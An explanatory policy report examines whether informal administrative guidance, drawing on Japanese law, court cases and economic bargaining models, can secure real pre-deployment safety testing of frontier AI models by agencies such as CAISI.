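# Whether informal administrative guidance can secure real safety testing from frontier AI developers

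## What administrative guidance is, and what counts as real safety testing

Administrative guidance (in Japanese, *gyosei shido*) is a request, recommendation or piece of advice that a government agency uses to get a firm to act in a certain way without issuing a legally binding order. Japanese ministries used it throughout the postwar decades to steer banks, drug makers and manufacturers, and still do. The American and British governments now get to examine the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in a very similar way, with an agency asking for a model and the developer agreeing to hand it over. The question is whether such requests can produce real safety testing. Much of the evidence comes from Japan, because its ministries were using guidance long before any AI agency existed.

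### The definition and the usual types

Japan used administrative guidance long before defining it in law. According to *Administrative Guidance* (Nakagawa, 1998), the phrase began as bureaucratic jargon, and the press made it famous in the 1960s and 1970s. In the best-known episode, during the 1973 oil shock, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) gave the big oil companies informal directions on prices and output. Article 2 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, defines administrative guidance as "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts" by which an agency seeks action or inaction from specified persons. The guidance must serve an administrative aim within the agency's jurisdiction, and it must not be a "disposition", the statute's word for an exercise of public authority.

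The jurisdiction requirement is easy to meet. A Japanese ministry's founding statute lists the subjects it is responsible for. Okitsu (2025), in *An Overview of Japanese Administrative Law*, gives the example of the land ministry, whose list includes the use and expropriation of land. That entry is enough for the ministry to ask a landowner to do something, but taking the land requires a separate statute that authorises it and sets conditions. An agency can therefore use guidance to pursue what Nakagawa calls "extrastatutory" goals, meaning policies that no legislature has adopted. Nakagawa complains that lawyers are reassured by the word "voluntary" and so have paid too little attention to where those policies come from.

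The English word "guidance" is also a little softer than the Japanese term, which, as Kaneko (2020) points out in *Axiology of Administrative Discretion (gyōsei sairyō) as Well as Administrative Guidance*, suggests instruction from a superior rather than a hint between equals. The 1993 statute, by contrast, makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials to penalise a refusal. Thirty years later, Nakagawa (中川, 2023) found in *行政指導* that the statute neither restrains nor encourages guidance, and that officials still give it as before.

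Textbooks usually sort guidance into three types by function. A set of notes for law examinees, Kato Seminar's *行政指導* (2021), sets them out:

- Regulatory guidance restricts what the recipient does, to the recipient's disadvantage. A request that broadcasters shorten their hours to save energy is an example.
- Mediating guidance brings an official into a private quarrel in the hope of settling it, such as one between the builder of a high-rise apartment block and the neighbours.
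- Promotional guidance offers information that helps the recipient, as when an adviser shows a farmer how to grow a new crop.

Nakagawa objects that these types overlap too much to help with legal analysis, and a request to test an AI model is an example of that overlap. The request is regulatory, since testing takes time and may reveal a reason to delay a product. But if the testers then explain to the developer how they broke the model's defences, they are also giving useful free advice. The types are still a useful reminder that a firm may have quite different reasons for agreeing to different requests, so its agreement to receive help is weak evidence that it would agree to a restraint.

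### Orders, guidelines and promises

Okitsu separates guidance from a binding order with a case from building regulation. Suppose that an owner has put up an unlawful structure. An order to demolish it imposes a duty on the owner whether the owner consents or not, so the agency needs a statute behind it, in this instance the Building Standards Act. If an official merely recommends removal and the owner complies, no such authority is necessary, because the owner has consented. An owner who ignores the recommendation has broken no duty that the recommendation created. (The structure is still unlawful, of course, and the order may follow.)

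Administrative guidance is addressed to a particular recipient. The Act defines published guidelines separately, as the common content of the guidance that an agency intends to give to many persons in the same position. *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (Inoue and Kamata, 2025) describes a recent example of each. In 2023, Japan's privacy regulator sent OpenAI a warning about transparency and safeguards. In April 2024, two ministries published AI guidelines for businesses in general. Neither document was legally binding, but only OpenAI had to decide how to answer a regulator that had addressed it by name.

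A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm that no law obliges it to keep, and the firm has a large say in the wording. An agency that issues guidance can compare a firm's conduct with what the agency asked for, but a commitment allows comparison only with what the firm was willing to write down, which may be vague. In practice the categories overlap. Companies make promises because governments have pressed them to, and a signed testing agreement is both a request and a promise.

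### What stands behind a request

Developers can lawfully refuse guidance, but an agency may have leverage over them. Leverage means anything the agency can grant or withhold in other matters that would put a developer at a disadvantage for refusing. Binding power, by contrast, is legal authority to order conduct, demand information or punish refusal.

An early case of administrative guidance came in the spring of 1952, when American demand for Japanese goods had fallen sharply and the textile industry was producing too much. MITI advised the industry to cut output. The advice had no legal force, but MITI informally let about ten textile firms know that any firm rejecting it might find no foreign currency available for its next month's supply of raw cotton. Mills could not import cotton without foreign currency, so controlling the currency amounted to controlling an import quota, and this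 gave firms a strong reason to comply.

Credit was a less visible source of government leverage. Johnson (1982), in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, reports that Japanese corporations supplied about 66 percent of their own capital before the war, but only around 16 percent by 1972, compared with 52 percent in the United States. Large firms borrowed the rest from the big city banks. Those banks had lent so much that they depended on guarantees from the Bank of Japan, which Johnson describes as in effect an operating arm of the Ministry of Finance. When an official made a request of a large manufacturer, both sides therefore knew, without saying so, that the government was involved in the firm's financing.

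Permits gave local governments similar leverage over housing developers. From the late 1960s, many cities asked developers for donations towards schools and told them to obtain the neighbours' consent before building. Most developers paid and negotiated, since a dispute that delayed construction could cost more than the donation. Article 34 of the 1993 Act was evidently written with such bargaining in mind. It bars officials from forcing compliance by threatening to exercise a licensing power when they cannot or do not intend to do so.

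Subsidies are a gentler instrument. Okitsu notes that Japanese agencies grant most subsidies without a specific statute, which tends to leave the agency broad discretion over who receives what. A firm that hopes for a future subsidy therefore has a reason to cooperate now.

Publicity is less dependable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Japanese prefectures could name businesses that ignored requests to close. An epidemiologist who advised Tochigi prefecture had warned that this would work as advertising, and later reported that customers had flocked to the named businesses. The pandemic also illustrates the last kind of leverage, the prospect of a law. In February 2021 the national parliament let governors issue an order when a business refused a request, with a fine of up to 300,000 yen for disobeying it. A business that expects such a law may prefer to cooperate early, while it can still influence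 the terms.

Few of the older sources of government leverage apply to AI. The large American developers do not need a ministry's permission to buy foreign currency, and no central bank backs their loans. Government contracts and the prospect of legislation are more likely to put pressure on them. How much is an empirical question, and the answer may change with each election.

### Why ministries preferred to ask

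Postwar ministries had practical reasons for relying on guidance. Their staffs were small, and their statutes were short and general, which left officials wide discretion. A request saved them the work of drafting a rule, getting it through parliament and enforcing it. It could also deal with problems that existing law had not foreseen, and firms often welcomed a system without penalties. The drawbacks fell mostly on other people. Citizens could not easily tell who was responsible for a policy, and anyone who objected to it had trouble finding something to challenge in court. Johnson doubted the popular explanation that the Japanese have a talent for consensus, observing that they did not cooperate during almost half of the fifty years his book covers, and that the government often engineered cooperation when it did occur. Japan's experience may be useful to anyone dealing with an AI company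 in California if guidance worked because of leverage and convenience, but it would be of little use if guidance depended on national character.

Most research on how well administrative guidance has worked comes from finance, medicines and manufacturing. In all three, officials were trying to influence firms that knew far more about their own loans, drugs or machines than the officials did, and AI agencies are in the same position.

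### Testing frontier AI models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Google DeepMind or xAI. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a simple evaluation, testers write a set of tasks, run the model on them and score the results against a standard fixed beforehand. The tasks might test a capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in software. They might also test safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse, by checking whether it will help a user who says he wants to make a weapon. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the dangerous knowledge, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the model is released to the public, when the developer can still fix faults without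 a recall.

In the United States this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI, whose main concern is national security, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the latest of these, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities, and specialists from other agencies may take part. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models that developers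 choose to share.

The number of evaluations, even a respectable forty, does not show whether any of them could have caught a serious problem. A superficial test satisfies the request on paper but is unlikely to find such a problem. In the rest of this report, "real safety testing" means testing that meets five conditions.

1. The tester has adequate access. For dangerous capabilities this usually means a version of the model without its safeguards, and enough use of it to try more than a few approaches. Where access is poor, the tester types questions into the finished product and records that it politely declined.
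2. The tester has enough time and skill. A test fails here if the model arrives three days before a fixed launch date, or if nobody on the team knows enough biology to judge the answers about pathogens.
3. The tester is independent of the developer. The usual failure is self-certification, in which the maker tests its own product and the agency relies on the maker's data.
4. Somebody able to check the results gets to see them. This need not be the general public, since a recipe for an attack should stay secret, but it has to be someone outside the developer and the testing team. The condition fails when a company announces that its model passed and no outsider ever learns what the test was.
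5. The results have consequences for release. If testers report a grave fault and the model goes out on the planned day, unchanged, this condition has failed however good the testing was.

Meeting all five conditions does not make a model safe, because competent people with full access can still miss things. The conditions are a minimum, and we judge both the Japanese evidence and the AI evidence against them.

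CAISI's work, as NIST describes it, partly meets these criteria. Access looks good, at least when developers supply the stripped-down versions. The testers do not work for the developers. But CAISI is also designated as industry's primary point of contact in the government, and this double role is a reason to check for capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. It is not evidence that capture has happened. The only consequence of testing in the announcement is "voluntary product improvements", so the developer still decides whether to release the model.

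Much of the argument about voluntary testing goes wrong by treating three questions as one: whether the firm agrees to the request, whether it does what it agreed to do, and whether the result reduces risk. A developer could sign an agreement in good faith, deliver every model on time, and still leave the public no safer because the agency had asked for the wrong test. Another might refuse to sign anything but quietly fix a fault that an outside researcher had reported. The first question is by far the easiest to answer, since a signature is public and a government has every reason to announce it. Checking whether the firm kept its word requires records that often only the firm and the agency hold. Judging whether risk fell also requires some idea of what would have happened without the request, which is hard to establish even for Japanese banks, where there are decades of data.

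## Why a firm would obey a request it may refuse: theory

Economists argue that a firm may agree to a request it could lawfully refuse because refusing might bring something worse. They developed this explanation for pollution, where governments often sign voluntary agreements with industry instead of regulating it.

The standard version is a bargaining model. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, consider a regulator that asks a polluter to cut its emissions. If the polluter refuses, the legislature may pass a law that requires a cut anyway. The polluter accepts when

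cost of the agreement ≤ probability of the law × cost of the law.

An agreement may cost both the firm and the regulator less than a law would. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a 1997 working paper by the same two economists, points out that an agreement can lower the firm's costs by leaving it more flexibility, and can also save on administration.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a factory faces a 40% chance of a law that would make it cut 100 tonnes of emissions at $100,000 a tonne, or $10 million in all. Refusing the regulator's request then has an expected cost of $4 million. Under an agreement the factory can choose its own methods, which cost only $80,000 a tonne, so it will accept any request up to 50 tonnes. A regulator that cares only about tonnes will not settle for less than 40, the expected cut if it leaves the matter to the legislature (40% of 100).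 Any figure between 40 and 50 suits both of them, and where they settle depends on bargaining power. The cut will be 50 tonnes if the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and 40 if the factory can.

Even the regulator's best result here is half of what the law would have required. But if the chance of a law were 90%, the range would run from 90 tonnes to about 112, and a strong regulator could get more than the legislature would have imposed. Segerson and Miceli conclude that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending largely on the size of the threat and on who has the bargaining power.

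An agreement usually burdens both sides less than a law would, so they can nearly always find one they would both sign. A signed agreement with an AI developer is therefore poor evidence that the agency asked for much.

The model also assumes that both sides know how likely a law is to pass, which nobody knows for AI, and that a firm that signs an agreement will keep it. The second assumption is reasonable for chimney emissions, because an inspector can measure them.

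### Haley: consent gives the firm a veto

John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, wrote in *Sheathing the Sword of Justice in Japan* (1982) that no industrial nation had weaker formal law enforcement than Japan. His book *Authority without Power* (1991) developed this point into a theory of government in which Japanese ministries had very wide authority, meaning that people accepted their right to intervene in business, but few means of compelling anyone. According to David Johnson's summary of the book in *Authority with Power* (1993), officials had to compromise with business to get compliance, which gave firms great leverage over them.

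Haley thought the ministries' weakness was easy to miss because officials could change what they asked for. Ramseyer (2009), in *John Haley and the American Discovery of Japanese Law*, quotes him on "a consistent pattern of compromise and negotiation" that amounted to failure, which ministries hid by withdrawing or recasting their original demands. This complicates measuring guidance by how often firms follow it. Ginsburg (2002), in *System Change?*, writes that compliance with guidance is nominally voluntary but "virtually always obtained". That could mean that ministries were formidable, or that they watered down each request until the firm would accept it. In the second case, compliance would be close to 100% and we would learn almost nothing from it. To judge between these readings, we need to know what the agency wanted before the negotiation started, and agencies rarely publish that.

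In a 1986 chapter on administrative guidance, Haley responded to critics who worried that Japanese law put few procedural controls on officials' discretion. Haley argued that the controls were hardly needed, since officials without power could not do much that was arbitrary. This is a good answer to concerns about firms, but a much weaker one to concerns about third parties, who may be harmed by a deal that suits both a ministry and a firm.

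Johnson had two objections to the theory. First, Haley counted only coercion as power, but an official who hands out subsidies and tax breaks can change what a firm does as effectively as one who hands out fines. Second, firms may anticipate what officials want, and what would happen if they did otherwise, and adjust before officials say anything. Johnson borrowed an example from a debate among political scientists about who ran postwar Japan. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party mostly left the ministries alone, but an observer could not tell from this whether the ministries governed or were so careful to do what the party wanted that it never had to interfere.

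Haley (1993), in *A Response to Johnson*, treated much of this as a dispute about labels. The Japanese word *aoi* covers everything from green to blue, so calling both a forest in northern Japan and the sky over Montana *aoi* is accurate but misleading. He thought that using "power" for all influence was misleading in the same way. He has a point, so this section distinguishes leverage from binding power. Johnson's subsidies are leverage, while the coercion that Haley found missing is binding power. Their remaining disagreement is mostly factual and concerns how much leverage a given ministry had over a given firm.

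In his reply, Haley also warns about exporting the Japanese experience. He recalls parents who sued a neighbour over the death of a child the neighbour had agreed to mind. Local shopkeepers then refused to serve the parents. Many Japanese were troubled that the community had condemned the lawsuit, but they did not object to the boycott as a method. Haley doubts that Americans would tolerate shopkeepers taking the law into their own hands. If he is right, social pressure gives an American agency less leverage than it gives a Japanese one.

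Still, he did not think informal regulation was peculiar to Japan. He wrote in 1987 that officials everywhere prefer it because it saves time and effort. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* examines a related complaint from American lawyers, that federal agencies follow their supposedly flexible guidance rigidly and so pressure firms to do the same.

### Young: officials as brokers

Michael Young offered a different account in a 1984 article, *Judicial Review of Administrative Guidance*, whose subtitle describes guidance as "governmentally encouraged consensual dispute resolution". On this view, an official's main job is to get people who disagree to settle. Young's two examples, according to Nakagawa, were MITI's request that car makers restrict their exports and official guidance in land-use planning. Nakagawa adds that when officials step into a private dispute, such as one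 over building, they may persuade both sides to accept a vague principle and leave them to work out the details.

Courts' reluctance to intervene is part of why firms comply with informal guidance. Ginsburg reports that Japanese judges protect a firm from guidance only once the firm has made its refusal absolutely clear, much as they stay out of disputes between landlords and tenants until private bargaining has plainly failed. A builder who cannot get a quick ruling has more reason to keep talking to the neighbours.

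Young's theory explains how a weak agency can achieve anything, which Haley's leaves a little mysterious. The agency can make it easier for people to reach a deal that they prefer to a long fight. But the theory fits best when one of the parties has an interest in a good outcome and can recognise one. A neighbour, for example, knows whether a proposed tower will block the sun from the garden. In a negotiation over AI testing, the people whom a dangerous model might harm are absent, and the agency has to act for them. A closer parallel is the pollution agreement between a Japanese local government and a factory, although its legal character is unsettled. Ridgley (1996), in *Environmental Protection Agreements in Japan and the United States*, considers three theories of what these agreements are, only one of which is informal guidance.

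### Responsive regulation: persuasion backed by penalties

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite would say that both accounts leave out the most important part, the penalties an agency can impose if persuasion fails. *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. An agency starts at the broad base, with advice and persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the agency moves up to a warning, then to fines and perhaps prosecution, and at the top it can take away the firm's licence. When the firm starts cooperating, the agency moves back down. Most cases never leave the base, and Ayres and Braithwaite argue that this is because firms know about the penalties above it. In their view, an agency with severe penalties available can be mild nearly all the time.

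When a firm refuses a request, officials in Haley's account of Japan revise it, whereas those following Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid escalate. If an agency has no penalties, Ayres and Braithwaite would expect its persuasion to become less effective as firms learn that refusing has no consequences. Haley would expect the agency to keep obtaining agreements, but weaker ones.

Postwar Japan is weak evidence that persuasion works by itself, though it can look like a counterexample to Ayres and Braithwaite because guidance lasted for decades without much formal power. The ministries had leverage, and Ginsburg writes that they often threatened, if implicitly, to use it. A company that declined a ministry's "suggestion" to join an export agreement might find, some months later, that it had not received a crucial permit for a factory at home. This was a makeshift version of the upper levels of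 Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with the disadvantage that no one could see it or appeal against it.

To escalate up the pyramid, an agency must also be able to see the misconduct. If a firm agrees politely to everything and then does a poor job, the agency may stay at the base because it does not know anything is wrong.

### Why a firm might sign and then test badly

The inequality from Segerson and Miceli, applied to testing, can be called the signing condition: a developer signs if its cheapest way of taking part costs no more than the expected loss from refusing. But the quality of a test is hard to see from outside, so there has to be a separate testing condition. The one below, with its figures, is an invented illustration and does not come from the literature. A developer tests for real when

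extra cost of a real test − what the developer itself gains from it ≤ chance of detection × loss if detected.

"Detection" here means that someone finds out the test was superficial. The loss might be a lawsuit, a cancelled contract or a much stricter law.

Suppose a real test costs $200 million, including the delay to the product, and a superficial one costs $20 million. Refusing to take part carries a 20% chance of losing $1.5 billion, an expected loss of $300 million. Even a real test is cheaper than that, so the developer agrees to take part.

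The developer now has to decide how well to test. A real test costs $180 million more than a superficial one. If a superficial test has a 10% chance of being detected, and detection would cost the developer $1,000 million, the expected penalty is $100 million and the superficial test is cheaper. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $200 million, so the developer runs the real test. It also runs the real test at a 10% chance of detection if the results are worth $100 million to it, because the net extra cost is then $80 million.

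The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars. The last row adds a case where detection is good but the threat behind the request is weaker.

| Case | Refuse | Superficial test | Real test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of detection | 300 | 120 | 200 | Superficial test |
| 20% chance of detection | 300 | 220 | 200 | Real test |
| 10% chance of detection, and a real test is worth 100 to the developer | 300 | 120 | 100 | Real test |
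| 20% chance of detection, but refusal carries only a 10% chance of loss | 150 | 220 | 200 | Refuse |

If the government in the first row made its threat five times as strong, so that refusal was certain to cost $1,500 million, the developer would have a much stronger reason to sign. It would still test superficially, because the penalty for a bad test would not have changed. An agency that wants real tests also needs a way to tell good tests from bad ones and a consequence for bad ones.

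The last row shows the opposite mistake. If an agency gets better at spotting superficial tests but its threat against refusal stays weak, the developer may stop participating. An agency with little leverage therefore has a reason not to examine the tests too closely.

Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others cannot observe how careful they are. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist that chooses how environmentally sound to make its products. When the monopolist deals with consumers only once, the possible outcomes include inefficient ones with low quality.

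Several benefits might make a real test worth $100 million to a developer. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) lists what firms gain from joining environmental schemes: a lighter regulatory burden, skills that competitors do not yet have, and a way to show customers that they behave responsibly. An AI developer might also find a fault before its customers do. But only some of these benefits depend on the quality of the test. Customers who cannot tell a real test from a superficial one will be equally impressed by both, so concern for its reputation gives a developer a reason to run a real test only if someone credible can vouch for the work.

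The arithmetic leaves out a lot. It treats a company as a single calculating person, when the safety staff and the people in charge of the launch may want different things. A conscientious developer might test properly even when it would gain more by not doing so. Counting conscience among the developer's gains would make the condition fit any behaviour and therefore explain nothing. A developer might also run a superficial test by accident, because nobody knows how to write a better one, and a bigger penalty would not help with that.

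The formula's most serious omission is harm to other people. It counts only the developer's loss, which cannot exceed what the company is worth. A fault that could do $50 billion of damage to the public may cost the developer only a small part of that, so the company could have little financial reason to run a test whose benefit to the public far exceeds its cost.

### When a rival refuses

The example so far assumes that the developer has no competitors. With a 20% chance of detection, it would run a real test at a cost of $200 million. Now suppose a rival refuses to take part and releases its model on schedule. If the delay from testing costs the developer another $150 million in lost customers, a real test costs $350 million, while a superficial test that doesn't delay the launch still costs $220 million. The developer therefore keeps participating but switches to superficial tests.

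The rival's refusal may also weaken the reason for signing. A legislature angry with the rival could pass a law covering the whole industry, including the developer that cooperated. If signing reduces the chance of the $1,500 million loss by only 10 percentage points instead of 20, it is worth $150 million, and the last row of the table applies again.

Firms also have a reason to free-ride, since one that stays out still benefits if the others' good behaviour prevents legislation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. In the model, some firms still have an incentive to take part despite the free-riding. A firm might tolerate free riders if its own departure would trigger the tax for everyone. There are only a few frontier developers, so each may well think that its departure would matter.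 A developer might even benefit from a rival's refusal, if hospitals or banks will pay more for the only model that an outsider has tested.

Even so, Japanese experience suggests that competition is usually a problem for guidance. In *Privatized Regulation*, Upham (1996) argues that informal enforcement can be brutally effective for a while, but lasts only if firms fear the market more than they dislike the guidance, or if complying gives them a share in a stable and profitable cartel. A cartel's extra profits can pay for its members' compliance. Safety testing creates no such profits unless it keeps new competitors out.

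### Repeated dealings: trust or capture

An agency and a developer will deal with each other again over later models, which can encourage the developer to behave well. In Cavaliere's model, a monopolist that sells to consumers repeatedly may choose higher quality because it can build a reputation, given certain assumptions about what consumers know. The same could hold for testing. Suppose that getting caught would also cost the developer in the first row of the table $200 million at each of its next four releases, because the agency would insist on slower checks. The loss if detected would rise from $1,000 million to $1,800 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $180 million, equal to the extra cost of a real test.

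But the agency could also lose its access by writing a harsh report, because under a voluntary agreement the developer decides whether the agency sees the next model. Suppose its testers respond by looking a little less hard, and the chance of detection falls from 20% to 10%. The developer then goes back to superficial tests, even though no one has taken a bribe or broken a promise.

This is one route to capture. George Stigler argued in 1971, in the classic economic theory of capture, that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. A firm has a lot at stake in a decision about its product and will spend heavily to influence it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to pay attention. Studies of Japan describe less obvious mechanisms.

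Officials' careers are one reason a firm might comply. Under *amakudari* (literally "descent from heaven"), Japanese officials retire, often before age 55, into companies and bodies they used to supervise. Ginsburg thinks this improves the flow of information and makes firms more likely to comply. It also means that younger officials defer to former bosses who now work for industry, and that they have to think about where they will end up themselves.

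Another factor is how government divides its work. In Japan, bankers dealt with the Ministry of Finance and farmers with the Ministry of Agriculture, whereas the newer American agencies often handle one problem, such as worker safety, across many industries. An agency that looks after only one industry has no others to compare it with. CAISI deals only with AI, so it is closer to the Japanese pattern in this respect.

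Officials may also let private parties make decisions. Upham found ministries delegating public power to private parties, and acting at most as overseers, in fields as different as land-use planning and broadcast licensing. Delegation spared officials a lot of procedure and technical work. It also left critics very little to challenge, because courts did not treat the private parties' decisions as public acts. Upham notes that two scholars of the housing-loan collapse of the 1990s called Japanese financial regulation a "regulatory cartel".

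Ministries also put academics and journalists on the councils that advised them on new laws. Ginsburg argues that this prevented bad publicity by co-opting people who might otherwise have been independent monitors. An AI agency could unintentionally co-opt potential critics in the same way if it invites outside experts to advise it under confidentiality agreements.

From outside, trust between an agency and a firm looks much the same as regulatory capture. In both cases, meetings are friendly, penalties are rare and the firm does what the agency asks. The difference appears when testers find a problem. An agency that has never delayed a release may have seen only safe models, or it may have stopped asking difficult questions.

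Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate also favour capture. They proposed bringing in a third party, such as a public interest group, with access to everything the regulator knows, a seat at the negotiations and its own right to take the firm to court. Access is the obvious difficulty for AI, since some test results would help an attacker. The government would have to trust the third party with secrets, and the third party could not depend on the agency or the developer to invite it back.

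## What Japanese law and court cases show about how voluntary guidance is

Lawsuits are the best public record of what Japanese officials did when a firm refused a request, because judges had to establish the facts before ruling. In most of the cases below, officials had no power to order what they wanted, but they controlled something the firm needed.

Ohashi explained in *Gyôsei shidô und Sanktionen* (1999) that a firm will usually comply with a mere request if the agency could order the same thing anyway. If the agency has no such power, officials may threaten to publish the firm's name, or to treat it badly when it next applies for a permit or a subsidy. Ohashi regarded this as essentially a threat to act unlawfully. Japan's Supreme Court has had to decide how much of such pressure to allow.

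### Apartment blocks: permits and water

In the Shinagawa case, which the Court decided in July 1985, neighbours had objected to a planned apartment block in Tokyo. Officials urged the developer to settle with them and held back its building permit in the meantime. As Nakagawa reads the ruling, a builder in a real dispute with its neighbours has some duty to society to try to cooperate. Officials could therefore delay the permit while a settlement was still possible, but only until the builder sent a "clear and sincere" message that it would no longer cooperate. The developer had filed a formal complaint with a review board, and Tokyo was liable for the delay after that.

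A builder that objected in private but kept negotiating had little protection under this rule, and the months of delay were lawful. The Court also let officials keep withholding a permit after a builder had clearly refused to comply, if the refusal offended a shared sense of justice, taking into account the builder's losses and the public need.

The city of Musashino, near Tokyo, had published guidelines for housing developers, and the mayor refused to supply running water to apartment blocks that did not follow them. In November 1989, in a criminal case against the mayor, the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful. In a second case, from February 1993, a developer sued the city after paying "contributions" towards schools and parks, which the guidelines set by a formula. Kaneko reports that some developers who did not follow the request for contributions got no water. The Court considered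 whether officials had really sought voluntary cooperation, and found that the city could be liable for damages.

Until the developer sued, anyone counting how often firms followed the guidelines would have counted its payment as voluntary compliance. Most developers had little reason to sue. Ohashi notes that a builder who complied with local guidance could expect its application to be handled quickly and could pass the extra cost on to the buyers of the flats.

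Nakagawa points out that the Court did not mention any duty to society in the 1993 ruling. He attributes the difference from Shinagawa to what the officials were doing. In Shinagawa they had intervened in a dispute between private parties, whereas Musashino was pursuing its own policy, which no legislature had adopted, so the Court insisted on real consent. A request to test an AI model looks more like Musashino's, because there is no private dispute to settle and the agency has usually written the policy itself.

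### Hospitals: a recommendation with a penalty elsewhere

A doctor wanted to open a hospital in Takaoka, in Toyama prefecture. By law, the governor had to permit any hospital that met the standards for buildings and staff. If the area already had enough hospital beds, the governor could recommend that the applicant drop the plan, but the Medical Care Act set no penalty for ignoring the recommendation. However, a 1987 health ministry circular told governors to take steps to exclude any hospital that opened against this advice from public health insurance.

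Between February and June 1996 the doctor applied five times to open a hospital with 100 beds, and officials sent back every application. They wanted the doctor to consult them first and to obtain a letter from the local medical association, though no law required either. The association firmly opposed the hospital, and its president chaired the council that allocated the area's remaining beds. In May 1996 the council gave the doctor none. At one meeting an official said that, even if the prefecture's guidance had no legal basis, the doctor should follow the rules to fit into local medicine. Okitsu mentions a common remark that frontline officials give such informal standards more weight than the law, and these officials seem to have done so.

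In March 1997 the doctor, now represented by lawyers, applied for 400 beds, and a month later sued over the lack of a decision. That September the prefecture invited three other hospitals to submit plans and gave them the last 103 beds. The day after those hospitals received their permits, the governor recommended that the doctor abandon the project because the area had enough beds. The doctor refused. In December the governor granted the permit, and an official sent a letter warning that the insurance system would exclude the hospital if it opened.

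Two lower courts dismissed the doctor's case, holding that nobody can sue to annul mere advice. The Supreme Court disagreed in July 2005. It reasoned that a hospital that ignored the recommendation was fairly certain to be excluded from the insurance system, and that in a country with universal insurance this meant giving up the hospital. The doctor could therefore challenge the recommendation without first building a hospital and waiting to be excluded. The case went back to the district court in Toyama, which annulled the recommendation. It found that officials had broken the law by returning the applications and had treated the doctor unfairly.

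Kaneko sees this as part of a trend towards recognising that guidance can bind in practice. In 2004, for example, the Court ruled that a quarantine office's notice of a food safety violation had legal effect, because the importer could not bring in the goods after receiving it.

Still, the 2005 ruling let hospitals challenge recommendations in court without removing the governors' leverage. In Kagoshima prefecture, the owner of a clinic ignored a similar recommendation and obtained a permit for a 104-bed hospital in an area that already had 330 beds too many. The governor refused to admit the hospital to the insurance system, and the Supreme Court dismissed the owner's appeal. A medical corporation in Kagawa prefecture won the right to challenge its recommendation and then lost the case. Courts may thus let officials link a request to a benefit the firm needs, if the link has a basis in law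 and officials apply it fairly. A rule excluding AI developers that refuse testing from government contracts would create a similar link. Whether the request for testing was still voluntary would depend on how much the developer needed the contracts.

### Oil: obeying is not a defence

The oil cartel case of February 1984 arose from the 1973 oil shock, when several oil companies agreed, with MITI's consent, to raise prices and limit output. Prosecutors charged them with running an illegal cartel, and at trial the companies replied that they had simply followed the ministry's directions.

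The Supreme Court accepted that this could be a defence, but only under narrow conditions. According to Nakagawa, the guidance had to address an emergency on the scale of the oil shock, statutory methods had to be insufficient to deal with it, and officials had to give the guidance in an appropriate manner. The companies lost because they had gone beyond MITI's directions by settling exact prices among themselves within the range it had set. The Court found nothing illegal in the ministry's guidance. Nakagawa, writing in 1998, knew of no case in which a firm had escaped liability on this ground.

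A firm that cooperates with its rivals at an official's request therefore carries much of the legal risk itself. AI developers could face the same risk if an agency asked them to agree among themselves on when to release their models.

### What the 1993 Act requires, and what it leaves out

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 turned some of this case law into general rules. Ohashi traces Articles 32 and 33 to the Shinagawa ruling. In Japanese Law Translation's version, the chapter on guidance (Articles 32 to 36-2) and the short chapter after it (Article 36-3) now read as follows.

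- Article 32: Officials must bear in mind that guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and must not treat a firm worse for refusing.
- Article 33: Once an applicant has said that it will not change or withdraw its application, officials must not obstruct its rights by continuing to press.
- Article 34: Officials must not bluff with their licensing powers.
- Article 35: Officials must tell the firm the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it. If they mention a licensing power, they must cite the law behind it, the conditions for using it, and why the case meets them. A firm that receives guidance orally can ask for it in writing.
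- Article 36: An agency that plans to give the same guidance to many firms must first draw up common guidelines and publish them.
- Article 36-2: A firm that officials have asked to correct a violation of law can request that the guidance stop, if it thinks the guidance does not meet the statute's requirements. The agency must then investigate.
- Article 36-3: Anyone who knows of a violation can ask the agency to issue guidance or an order against it.

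The last two articles, which parliament added in 2014, apply only to guidance that has a basis in a statute and aims to correct a violation. A request to cut exports, or to submit an AI model for tests that no law requires, meets neither condition, so the articles that look most useful to a firm or a worried outsider don't cover it.

Officials do not have to provide a written copy or publish guidelines if there is a "special hindrance to administrative affairs", which the Act does not define. A firm also has to ask for the written copy, and one that wants to stay on good terms with a ministry may prefer not to. Even when a firm asks, the chapter gives nobody else a right to see the document or to learn whether the firm complied. The chapter sets no penalty for officials who break its rules.

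Article 3 contains two larger gaps. It exempts guidance by local governments, so the chapter would not have covered the officials in Shinagawa or Musashino, although local governments can adopt similar rules. It also exempts guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information an agency needs for its work. Japan's AI law of 2025 also began by relying on guidance, and access to an AI model for testing might well count as such information. If so, a developer in Japan could not use the chapter to insist on a written request.

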